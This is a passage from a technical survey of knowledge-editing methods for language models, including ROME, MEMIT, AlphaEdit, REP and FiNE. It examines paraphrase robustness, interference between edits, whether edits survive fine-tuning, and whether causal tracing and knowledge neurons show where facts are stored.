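By the ROME equations, the fraction of an edit for the activation vector $k_*$ that reaches a prompt with the vector $k'$ is

$$\rho = \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k'}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

$\rho$ is 1 at the edited vector. Suppose the old answer scored 4 points above the new one before the edit, and the new answer scores 2.2 points above the old one afterward, which gives it 90% of their joint probability. The edit has moved the difference by 6.2 points. If later layers pass the change on in proportion, another prompt gets the new answer only if $\rho$ is above $4/6.2 \approx 0.65$. A stronger edit that puts the new answer 8 points ahead would lower this threshold to about 0.33. It would work on more rewordings, but it would also change the answers about any unrelated subject whose vector is that similar.

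Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured a normalised form of this similarity in Llama 2 for 100 CounterFact facts. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each subject ten times (for example, "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia"), shuffled the tokens of the subject's name, and put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text in front of the prompt. Rephrasing or shuffling generally lowered the similarity from 1 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random vector. Adding the long context lowered it less, to between 0.2 and 0.9.

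Yan and colleagues also looked for unrelated text with a vector similar to the subject's. In about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia, one of the closest matches for "Michael Jordan" was a passage about basketball ending in "Kobe", and one for the car "BMW Z3" was a passage ending in "The Toyota Celica". They conclude that editing one subject would inevitably affect such neighbours. However, the similarity scores are not normalised, so they do not measure what fraction of an edit would reach a neighbour. Searching 80 million tokens for the ten closest matches will also find extreme cases. In the same paper, ROME left 96.1% of the tested facts about related subjects intact.

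On a test set of 400 facts, ROME always succeeded on the edited prompt, but on only about 62% of prompts with a rephrased subject and 13% with a shuffled one. The shuffled names are a questionable test, because "ia Sloven" is not a name for Slovenia and an edit arguably should not apply to it. With the long context, ROME still succeeded 89.8% of the time, so a large drop in similarity is often harmless. ROME may work well here because it averages the activation vector over 50 random prefixes.

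An edit can fail on a paraphrase even when the activation vector at the subject's name is unchanged, as it is when only the text after the subject is reworded. ROME succeeded on only 63.8% of ordinary CounterFact paraphrases, although these put much less irrelevant text before the subject than the long-context test does. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the rewording itself, which changes what later layers do with the edited output.

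*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that after successful edits in zsRE's question format, the model failed to produce the new answer about 70% of the time when the prompt was a sentence to complete. In one example, after a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL answered "1904" when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

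### A separate pathway for edited facts

Yan and colleagues try to make the edit work on rewordings by correcting the activation vector before it reaches the second matrix. Their module, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), is a small adapter between the two matrices:

$$\hat{k} = k + \mathrm{gate}(k)\,\mathrm{proj}(k)$$

The projection moves the vectors of rephrased subjects closer to $k_*$. The gate assigns each token a number that determines whether the adapter changes its vector. When the gate is closed, the second matrix receives the original vector, which limits the effect on other subjects.

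Training increases the similarity between $k_*$ and the corrected vectors of the rephrased subjects. Yan and colleagues divide each corrected vector by its length, because the adapter otherwise learned to raise the score by making the vectors longer. A second term in the loss keeps $k_*$ itself from moving. REP keeps the existing value edit but changes when it takes effect, so it works much like a key edit, although it changes neither the keys nor the values.

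The table shows success rates in Llama 2 on CounterFact before and after adding REP. EMMET is a version of ROME that can make many edits at once. "Seen" means the adapter trained on the same subject wordings and contexts, though without the new answer.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | EMMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased subject, seen | 61.0 → 88.0 | 73.3 → 89.9 | 59.7 → 94.4 |
| Rephrased subject, unseen | 62.6 → 75.5 | 73.4 → 84.4 | 60.9 → 82.9 |
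| Shuffled subject, unseen | 13.7 → 28.7 | 32.0 → 45.2 | 16.5 → 42.5 |
| Long context, unseen | 89.8 → 91.3 | 94.3 → 94.2 | 83.0 → 88.6 |
| Ordinary paraphrases | 63.8 → 66.9 | 71.9 → 74.2 | 63.0 → 68.4 |
| Related facts left intact | 96.1 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 93.8 → 92.2 |

REP removes between a third and just over half of the failures on rephrased subjects that the adapter has not seen. It helps much less with ordinary paraphrases, which is consistent with many of them failing in later layers. Each experiment changed only one fact, so it is unclear whether adapters for thousands of facts would interfere with each other.

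### Several facts about one subject

The vector at the end of a subject's name contains no information about the relation, so ROME and MEMIT use almost the same vector for every fact about that subject. If an editor wants to change both the team and the citizenship of a basketball player called James, the two edits will use almost the same vector.

When ROME makes the two edits one after the other, the second edit replaces the layer's output for that vector. ROME's loss penalizes changes only to what the model predicts after "James is a", so it does not protect the new team.

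MEMIT can make both edits at once, but the least-squares solution is a compromise. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the changes in output that the two facts require, and let $s = k_*^{\top} C_0^{-1} k_*$, as in the earlier comparison of ROME and MEMIT. If both facts have exactly the same activation vector, a single-layer version of MEMIT changes the output by

$$\frac{s}{1+2s}\,(r_1 + r_2)$$

For large $s$, this is the average of the two changes. If editing the team requires a change of $(2,0)$ and editing the citizenship requires $(0,2)$, the output moves by about $(1,1)$. Each fact gets half the change it requires, even though $(2,2)$ would have been enough for both.

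CounterFact is a poor test of this problem because it has only 1.1 records per subject on average. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) therefore built a dataset with 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. They used it to compare six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, repeating each test 30 times. In one condition all the edits concerned the same subject, and in the other each edit concerned a different one.

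ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, scored much lower when the edits shared a subject. The other three methods, which included fine-tuning, showed little difference, but they are not a solution because they were generally less effective and their scores had less room to fall. In a further test, Duan and colleagues varied only whether the first and last edits in a sequence had the same subject. The first edit did much worse when the subjects matched, so the last edit must have damaged it.

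The activation vectors suggest the same cause. When Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to edit two facts about one subject in GPT-J, the activation vectors for the two edits had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded less often than when the two facts were about different subjects. In their preliminary test, specificity did not change with the number of edits per subject, so testing with neighbourhood prompts would not reveal the problem.

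Duan and colleagues do not propose a remedy. One option would be to edit at a later token, where the vector also reflects the relation. Training repeatedly on all the facts, as in the breadth-first method of Yang and colleagues, might also help, because each pass would correct facts that updates for the others had overridden. Yang and colleagues did not test this method specifically on several facts about one subject.

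### Many edits in sequence

Edits about different subjects also interfere, but more slowly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* reports experiments in which no subject appears twice. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, and kept testing the earlier edits. They also tested the models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

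With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, but the model gradually lost earlier edits, and its specificity and performance on other tasks declined. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose nearly all the earlier edits and its ability to do the other tasks. Soon after, new edits stopped working too.

The fact that triggered this collapse also ruined the model when ROME edited that fact first, so the collapse was not the accumulated effect of many small changes. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The collapse therefore comes from a flaw in how ROME handles certain facts, and it is weak evidence about how many facts a value matrix can hold. R-ROME, a revised version designed to prevent such collapses, did no better than ROME on rephrased subjects in the single-edit tests by Yan and colleagues (58.9% against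 61.0%). This suggests that the collapse and the failure on rephrased subjects have different causes.

With MEMIT, GPT-J forgot about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME and did not suddenly collapse until around 1,400 edits. Editing the facts at which it collapsed did no such damage when MEMIT edited them first, so here the accumulated changes do seem to matter. The researchers suggest that MEMIT is more stable because it spreads each edit over several layers. They used it to change one fact at a time, although its designers intended it for large batches.

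These results are from early 2024 and concern old models, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) report zsRE efficacy of 34.62% with MEMIT and 2.01% with ROME in sequential tests on Llama 3 8B.

### New facts about familiar-looking names

If interference depends on similar activation vectors, new facts should do less damage when their subjects look nothing like the ones the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B which real countries a large number of invented places belong to. In one condition, the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and in the other they had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

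The model learned all the new facts in both conditions, from a thousand to a million of them. With a million name-like places, however, its accuracy on known facts kept out of training fell 39 percentage points from its peak. The drop was at most 4 points with the random identifiers, even for a million new facts.

A lack of capacity does not easily explain this, since the random identifiers add just as many facts. The facts were also equally unfamiliar in both conditions, which counts against the idea that training on unfamiliar facts simply teaches a model to guess.

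Kaplan and colleagues then replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers, which gave them four levels of resemblance. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities. Each condition had 10,000 new facts.

| Kind of name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts (points) |
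|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain the pattern with a linear associative memory. When the memory learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" for Milan also rises. This side effect is the product of two factors, one that depends on the answers and one that depends on how much the representations of Bergadena and Milan overlap. The side effect of a gradient value edit has the same form, with activation vectors in place of these representations. In the model, the chance of forgetting an old fact rises with the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with it.

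This model gets the order of the four conditions right, but it makes a wrong prediction when the cosines in the table are plugged in. A mean cosine of 0.45 implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.2, so the squared overlaps of a million identifiers would total at least 200,000, while those of ten thousand name-like places could total at most 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused less (at most 4 points against 10.3). Perhaps all the representations share a large common component that has little to do with interference. Kaplan and colleagues say that the model predicts only orderings.

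The representations of old subjects are also fixed in the model, but they moved in the experiment. Kaplan and colleagues measured this movement as one minus the cosine similarity between a known place's layer-14 representations before and after training. It reached about 5% in every condition as the transformer learned the question format, then stayed there for the identifiers but rose to about 11% for the name-like places. Some of the forgetting could therefore come from changed inputs to later layers rather than from overlapping changes to one stored memory.

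The experiment trained the whole model, so it did not test value edits. Still, it shows that the number of new facts poorly predicts the damage they do. Real editing is closer to the harmful condition, since people mostly want to change facts about people, places and organisations with ordinary names.

### Edits that disappear after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune an edited model for some other purpose, which can change both the edited values and the coefficients that activate them. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method to see how many edits survive. Most of the fine-tuning used commonsense questions unrelated to the edited facts.

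The table shows efficacy on zsRE after 10,000 edits. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that handles the size and direction of the weights separately.

| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 96.63 | 66.52 | 67.83 | 89.38 |
| | AlphaEdit | 89.81 | 49.97 | 23.64 | 74.62 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 62.61 | 20.34 | 20.65 | 63.39 |
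| | AlphaEdit | 62.34 | 25.80 | 27.47 | 22.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 48.62 | 48.64 | 48.23 | 14.00 |
| | AlphaEdit | 84.31 | 46.03 | 45.38 | 24.44 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are easier to remove than MEMIT's. In this table, AlphaEdit lost more points in seven of the nine comparisons, but it sometimes started with a higher score. In Llama 2, it started far ahead of MEMIT, and the two were almost level after LoRA. In GPT-2 XL, they started level, and AlphaEdit kept slightly more of its edits after LoRA but far fewer after full fine-tuning. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit's 10,000 edits to GPT-J survived LoRA completely, while MEMIT's efficacy fell by nearly 5 points.

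Fine-tuning can lower an edit's score without restoring the old fact. For example, a model such as GPT-J might say after an edit that the engraver Laurent Cars was employed in Philadelphia instead of Paris, and after fine-tuning that he was employed in London. On CounterFact, full fine-tuning left AlphaEdit's efficacy in Llama 2 at about 48%, whether there had been 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits. An unedited model usually prefers the old object, so efficacy should have fallen well below 48% if fine-tuning had only undone the edits. A score so close to 50% suggests that fine-tuning disrupted the model's knowledge of these subjects more generally.

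Fine-tuning can also stop an edit from working without changing the weights that hold it. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers of Llama 2 that AlphaEdit had not edited, efficacy on 1,000 CounterFact facts fell from about 99% to 60.30%. The edited values had not changed, so either earlier layers no longer produced the right activation vector or later layers no longer turned the edited layers' output into the new answer, but the experiment does not show which.

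Cheng and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning only some layers removes more edits than fine-tuning all of them, but the evidence is doubtful. In an earlier version of the paper, the table for this comparison gives an efficacy of 90.55% after fine-tuning all layers of Llama 2, while the main results give 52.40% with LoRA and 56.90% with DoRA for the same edits.

Cheng and colleagues see some benefit in edits fading, because fine-tuning might remove malicious ones. The simplest way to keep a wanted edit is to make it again after fine-tuning, or to include the edited facts in the fine-tuning data.

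### Protecting existing activation vectors

AlphaEdit belongs to a family of null-space methods, which try to prevent interference by changing the second matrix only in directions that existing facts do not use. Let the columns of $A$ be activation vectors from ordinary text. The editor constructs a projection matrix $P$ with $PA = 0$, which removes every direction that these vectors contain. For any update $\Delta$,

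$$(W + \Delta P)A = WA$$

so the layer's output for the old vectors stays exactly the same. In practice, ordinary text uses nearly every direction at least slightly. Editors therefore treat directions below a small threshold as unused, and the protection is only approximate.

Lyu and colleagues use an update that, for a single fact requiring an output change of $r$, is

$$\Delta P = \frac{r\,(P k_*)^{\top}}{1 + k_*^{\top} P k_*}$$

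The 1 in the denominator comes from a penalty on large updates. In the small layer from the earlier examples, suppose we want to preserve the output for the activation vector $(1,0)$ while making an edit with $k_* = (1,1)$. The projection keeps only the second coordinate, so $Pk_* = (0,1)$ and the edit changes only the second value. The output for $(1,0)$ stays the same, and the output for $(1,1)$ moves only halfway to its target because of the penalty.

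AlphaEdit computes $P$ once, before the first edit, so $P$ does not protect the vectors of facts added later. A separate term in AlphaEdit's loss protects them, but Lyu and colleagues show that this term grows as edits accumulate, leaving new edits less and less freedom. Their method, EvoEdit, removes each edit's directions from $P$ before making the next edit. They report that EvoEdit has better retention than existing methods over as many as 10,000 edits and runs up to 3.5 times as fast.

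This addresses the gradual forgetting of edits about different subjects, but the same rule makes it hard to edit one subject more than once. After EvoEdit has changed James's team, the activation vector for "James" is among the protected ones. If the edit to his citizenship uses the same vector, then $Pk_*$ is zero, and so is the second update. The exact version of the method would therefore block the citizenship edit, as well as any later edit to his team when he moves again. The real method uses a threshold and the vectors are not quite identical, so it may still make some of the change.

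Null-space methods do not solve the rewording problem either. They protect the outputs for recorded vectors, but a rephrased subject produces a new vector. The update above changes the output for another vector $k'$ by a fraction $k_*^{\top} P k' / k_*^{\top} P k_*$ of the full edit, so only similarity within the unused directions matters. Two wordings could produce vectors that are similar overall but differ in those directions.

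AlphaEdit's dependence on rarely used directions might also explain why its edits often fade. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can change these directions freely because they barely affect the loss on the fine-tuning data. This is plausible, but a direct test would have to measure how much fine-tuning changes $Pk_*$ for each edited fact and check whether the model mainly loses the facts with the largest changes.

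### Adding a new cell

Instead of looking for unused directions among the existing cells, an editor can add a cell for each new fact. Huang and colleagues put the idea in the title of their 2023 paper, *Transformer-Patcher: One Mistake Worth One Neuron*. The key-value adaptors of Zhu, Lan and colleagues also add new pairs. With ReLU, a new cell adds

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(k_{\text{new}} \cdot x - b)\, v_{\text{new}}$$

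to the layer's output, where $b$ is a threshold.

The key and the threshold determine which other inputs the edit affects. Suppose all inputs have length 1 and the edited input is $(1,0)$. With the key $(2,0)$ and a threshold of 1, the coefficient is 1 at the edited input and 0.6 at an input with a cosine similarity of 0.8. With the key $(10,0)$ and a threshold of 9, the coefficient is still 1 at the edited input but 0 at the other. The second setting protects neighbouring subjects better, but it fails on a reworded prompt that is equally far away. If the neighbour is closer to the edited input than the rewording is, no threshold can include the rewording and exclude the neighbour.

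Adding new cells works better than editing a shared matrix when storing several facts about one subject. If two cells respond to "James", one with value $r_1$ and the other with $r_2$, the output changes by the full $r_1 + r_2$, so the second edit does not overwrite the first. But both cells are active whenever the prompt mentions James, so later layers must still select the value that fits the question, unless the editor places the cells at a token where the prompt has already specified the relation.

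A new cell can also weaken or switch off if its input later changes. If fine-tuning shifts the input until its cosine similarity to the original is 0.9, the first cell's coefficient falls to 0.8 and the second cell switches off.

### Whether key edits have the same weaknesses

The experiments in this section tested value edits, methods that are not limited to either matrix, or training of the whole model. None tested a change to the first matrix alone, so they do not show that key edits would do better.

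There is some mathematical reason to expect similar problems with key edits. A value edit leaves the keys fixed, so the activation vector can change only if the layer's input changes, and the effect of a key edit depends directly on that input. A key edit applied only at the end of a subject's name would also affect the subject's other facts, because the input there is the same for all of them. Qiu and colleagues found that key edits usually worked on more paraphrases than value edits, but they did not test long contexts, several facts about one subject, thousands of edits or later fine-tuning.

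The fine-tuning test would be the easiest to adapt. One could edit the same facts into the keys of one copy of a model and the values of another until both copies gave the new answers with equal probability, then fine-tune both on the same unrelated questions.

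## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

A successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the old fact, even when the edit works on new wordings as well as on the original prompt. An edit can work by overriding, adding a stronger signal for the new answer while the old fact stays intact somewhere else. Much of the early work on editing concluded from successful edits that the model stored the fact in the edited weights, but later experiments suggest that overriding is common.

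### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to choose where to apply ROME. They run the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model usually loses the answer.
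3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer they put back the state from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Let $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{\text{restored}}$ be the probabilities of the right answer in these runs. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_*$$

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" for the Space Needle prompt was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised it to 0.462, that state would account for half of the total effect.

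Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

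In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored an early state but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. The model therefore seems to need the feed-forward layers in between to get from the subject's name to the answer. They proposed that middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and add its known properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt.

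This is good evidence that the outputs of those layers matter, but it does not distinguish the role of the keys from that of the values. All three runs use the same weights, so within a feed-forward layer only the input and the coefficients differ between the clean run and the corrupted one. Restoring the layer's output restores the whole sum $\sum_i c_i v_i$.

Meng and colleagues then used editing as a check, applying ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and paraphrase success peaked at layer 18. They took the match with causal tracing as confirmation that these layers store facts. Other researchers have since used tracing to decide where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), for example, traced a toy model with two layers, found higher scores for the first feed-forward layer, and edited that one.

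### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for individual memory cells. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a missing word, and 27,738 facts with several prompts each. For every prompt they gave each cell a score at the position of the missing word. If $\bar{c}_i$ is the cell's normal coefficient and $P(c)$ is the probability of the right answer when the coefficient equals $c$, the score is

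$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar{c}_i \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{c}_i)\, d\alpha$$

The integral adds up the changes in probability as the coefficient rises from zero to its normal value, so it equals $P(\bar{c}_i) - P(0)$. A cell scores 0.3 if switching it off lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.5. (Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps.)

They kept the cells that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, and then only those that recurred in most prompts for the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. They had adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average for each relation was between two and five, so the small number is not itself a finding. The small overlap between facts is more interesting. Two facts shared 1.23 cells on average if they had the same relation, and 0.09 if they had different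 relations.

Dai and colleagues changed both the coefficients and the values of these cells. Setting the coefficients to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When they picked cells by the size of the coefficient alone, suppression lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The 29% fall results largely from how they selected the cells, since the score is higher for cells whose removal lowers that probability. About 71% of the probability remained on average, so recall did not depend on these cells alone.

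To change a fact, they edited the values:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - e_{\text{old}} + 8\, e_{\text{new}}$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the word vectors of the two answers. In a test with ten facts per relation, the new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same change to random cells never succeeded. However, a random cell is usually almost inactive on a given prompt, and changing its value then has little effect whatever it stores. Random cells with similar coefficients would have been a fairer control. The edit also writes the new answer straight into the value, which could work at any cell that is active enough.

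The edits did worse in other models. Meng and colleagues found that knowledge-neuron edits in GPT-2 XL had an efficacy of 28.7% on CounterFact, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model.

The two searches also gave different depths. Dai and colleagues found cells near the top of BERT, while causal tracing pointed to the middle of GPT-2 XL. Both results could be right, since the models differ and the first search focused on the missing word while the second focused on the subject's name. A cell near the missing word may help express an answer that the model retrieved much earlier.

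### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and editing works by rewriting what is there, an edit should work best where the tracing effect is largest. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J answered correctly. They measured each fact's tracing effect layer by layer, restoring the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers at a time, and then applied ROME at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was the share of the possible gain that an edit achieved:

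$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 51% scores 0.5.

At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME still changed them by editing layer 6.

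The 94.7% probably reflects little more than ROME's failure in the last tested layer, because its average score was above 96% in all the others. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they measured success on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, zsRE or other editing methods, so the high scores probably don't fully explain it.

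The match that Meng and colleagues reported does not contradict this, because they compared averages over many facts. Suppose tracing points to layer 6 for 60 of 100 facts and to layer 18 for the other 40, while all 100 are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average tracing effect and the average editing success may then both peak at layer 6, even though tracing points to the wrong layer to edit for 40 facts.

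Hase and colleagues also tested other tasks, in case replacing a fact was the wrong one for this comparison. They tried erasing the right answer, strengthening it, and training the model to give it when the subject's vectors contained noise, as in causal tracing. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in editing success after accounting for the layer. The connection was strongest for the task with noisy subjects, which has little practical use. Tracing did not help much even with erasure, where one would most expect the location of the old fact to matter.

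Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers over five or ten others. They still see value in causal tracing, which correctly identified the last token of the subject as a good place to edit. In their view, it shows which internal states carry the information, not which weights an editor should change.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If that is true, a successful edit to one of these layers can show that the layer is able to store the fact, but not that the original fact was stored there.

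### The same search finds cells for grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the search for knowledge neurons to find cells that influence BERT's grammatical choices, such as choosing "those" over "that" in "Carl cures ___ horses". One cell in layer 9 turned up for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". A cell in layer 10 turned up for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". Grammar was about as localised as facts, as measured by the number of cells and how consistently they recurred, and its cells were in the same top layers.

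Switching off the plural cell lowered the probability of plural words that were not used in the search, such as "two" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but usually appears with plural ones. The cell's effect therefore seems to depend more on which words occur together than on a grammatical rule.

These interventions shifted probabilities but seldom changed the prediction. In the test with "those" and "that", BERT's accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%, and in three related tests it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier results in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded in 1.66% of cases for GPT-J on CounterFact and 47.86% for T5-XL.

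Causal tracing did not clearly separate facts from grammar either. Niu and colleagues could not distinguish the early peak in the feed-forward layers from the late peak in attention for grammatical prompts, or for many facts.

They also tested whether ROME's edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still treated Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still a dentist for "tooth pain". ROME nearly always succeeded on the edited prompts but much less often on reversals and synonyms. The failures on reversals are unsurprising, since Meng and colleagues treat the two directions as separate facts. The failures on synonyms count more against the idea that ROME had found and rewritten a single record.

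Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. This is partly a dispute over words. In the editing literature, a link from "Canada" and "capital" to "Ottawa" is an association whether or not it counts as knowledge, and it must still be somewhere in the weights. The results for grammar are more relevant to where that link is stored, because they show that the search finds cells that influence a particular word, and a cell can do that for many reasons other than storing a fact.

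### A more precise choice of cells

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, accept that causal tracing is a poor guide and argue that editors need to locate facts more precisely. Their method, FiNE, scores each cell by how much it directly adds to the old answer at the last token of the prompt. This is the same product $c_i \, e_w \cdot v_i$ that Geva and colleagues computed for individual tokens. FiNE then trains a change to the values of the highest-scoring cells, about 20 per fact in GPT-J, leaving the last few layers unchanged. It is therefore a value edit, but it changes roughly a thousandth as many weights as ROME.

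Pan and colleagues also ran a control, which any claim about where a fact is stored needs. They repeated the edits with randomly chosen cells instead of the selected ones, and ran ROME without causal tracing. In the table, "Aliases" is the success rate when a prompt uses another name for the subject, and "Other facts kept" is the percentage of answers about the subject's other attributes that stayed the same.

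| Model | Method | Edit success | Aliases | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | FiNE | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| | FiNE, random cells | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| | ROME | 99.2 | 74.1 | 37.4 |
| | ROME, no tracing | 96.2 | 68.6 | 49.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| | FiNE, random cells | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
| | ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 |
| | ROME, no tracing | 96.8 | 70.2 | 62.9 |
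| Llama 3 8B | FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| | FiNE, random cells | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |
| | ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 |
| | ROME, no tracing | 96.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 |

The choice of cells matters for aliases, where random cells did 11 to 30 points worse than the selected ones. But in Llama 3 the edit succeeded every time even with random cells, which can hardly all have stored the fact. Random cells also preserved the subject's other facts nearly as well as the selected ones did, and far better than ROME. Most of FiNE's advantage on that measure must therefore come from something other than the choice of cells, perhaps from changing so few weights. When Pan and colleagues confined FiNE to one layer of Llama 2, it succeeded on at least 99% of facts at each of the five depths tested, from layer 5 to layer 25.

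The selected cells do not look like records of single facts either. For Pooja Hegde's Indian citizenship, the top cell in GPT-J promotes "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai". Changing its value could affect answers about anyone from India. The dataset behind the table would rarely reveal such damage, because only 0.9% of its locality prompts change the subject.

FiNE's scoring method comes from earlier work by Pan and colleagues on models that handle images and text. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports that switching off the neurons chosen by Pan's method disturbed other knowledge very little, but also suppressed the target knowledge less than switching off those chosen by a rival method. A neuron can thus contribute directly to an answer without the answer depending much on it.

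### What changes inside the model after an edit

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) use an edit as a probe by comparing the model's internal features before and after it. They edited Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT and traced its answers through a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer. They used the same transcoder for the original and edited models, so they could match features between the two.

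In the main example, the edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. New features appeared at the last token of the subject in layers 7 to 10, within the range that MEMIT had edited, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. The features that disappeared were mostly at the end of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25, and at the words "in the". One of the lost features responded to text about the Louvre. Two other edits produced the same pattern.

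If MEMIT had replaced a record of "Paris" at the subject's name, we would expect features related to Paris to disappear there too. They disappeared mainly at the end of the prompt, which fits overriding better, since the new signal enters early and the old answer fades where the model makes its prediction. This evidence is weak because the transcoder was trained on the unedited model and reproduced the edited one less faithfully on the edited prompts. Some of the new features also appeared in a dozen unrelated edits, so they probably reflect how MEMIT makes edits rather than the fact itself.

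Friedman and Song tested the selected features on 24 edits by changing their activations in the original model. Activating the top 5% of the new features raised the new answer's score by 9.98 points, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their overall influence on the answer. Their selection was no better than choosing by influence at lowering the old answer's score (42.4 points against 41.3), and it did worse after they filtered out small changes. The settings they tried included reversing a feature at up to eight times its original strength, so this was not a simple removal test.

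Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, ask whether where training succeeds is informative. They trained LoRA adapters in the early, middle or late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. New facts were easiest to learn in the late layers, and new words for existing concepts in the early ones. Training all the layers worked best for facts, with 89.6% accuracy on direct questions and paraphrases. The differences between tasks largely persisted when they matched the number of trainable weights, so location affects learning. But late layers may suit new facts because they are close to the output, which would not show that the model stores its old facts there.

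### Overriding an answer through keys or values

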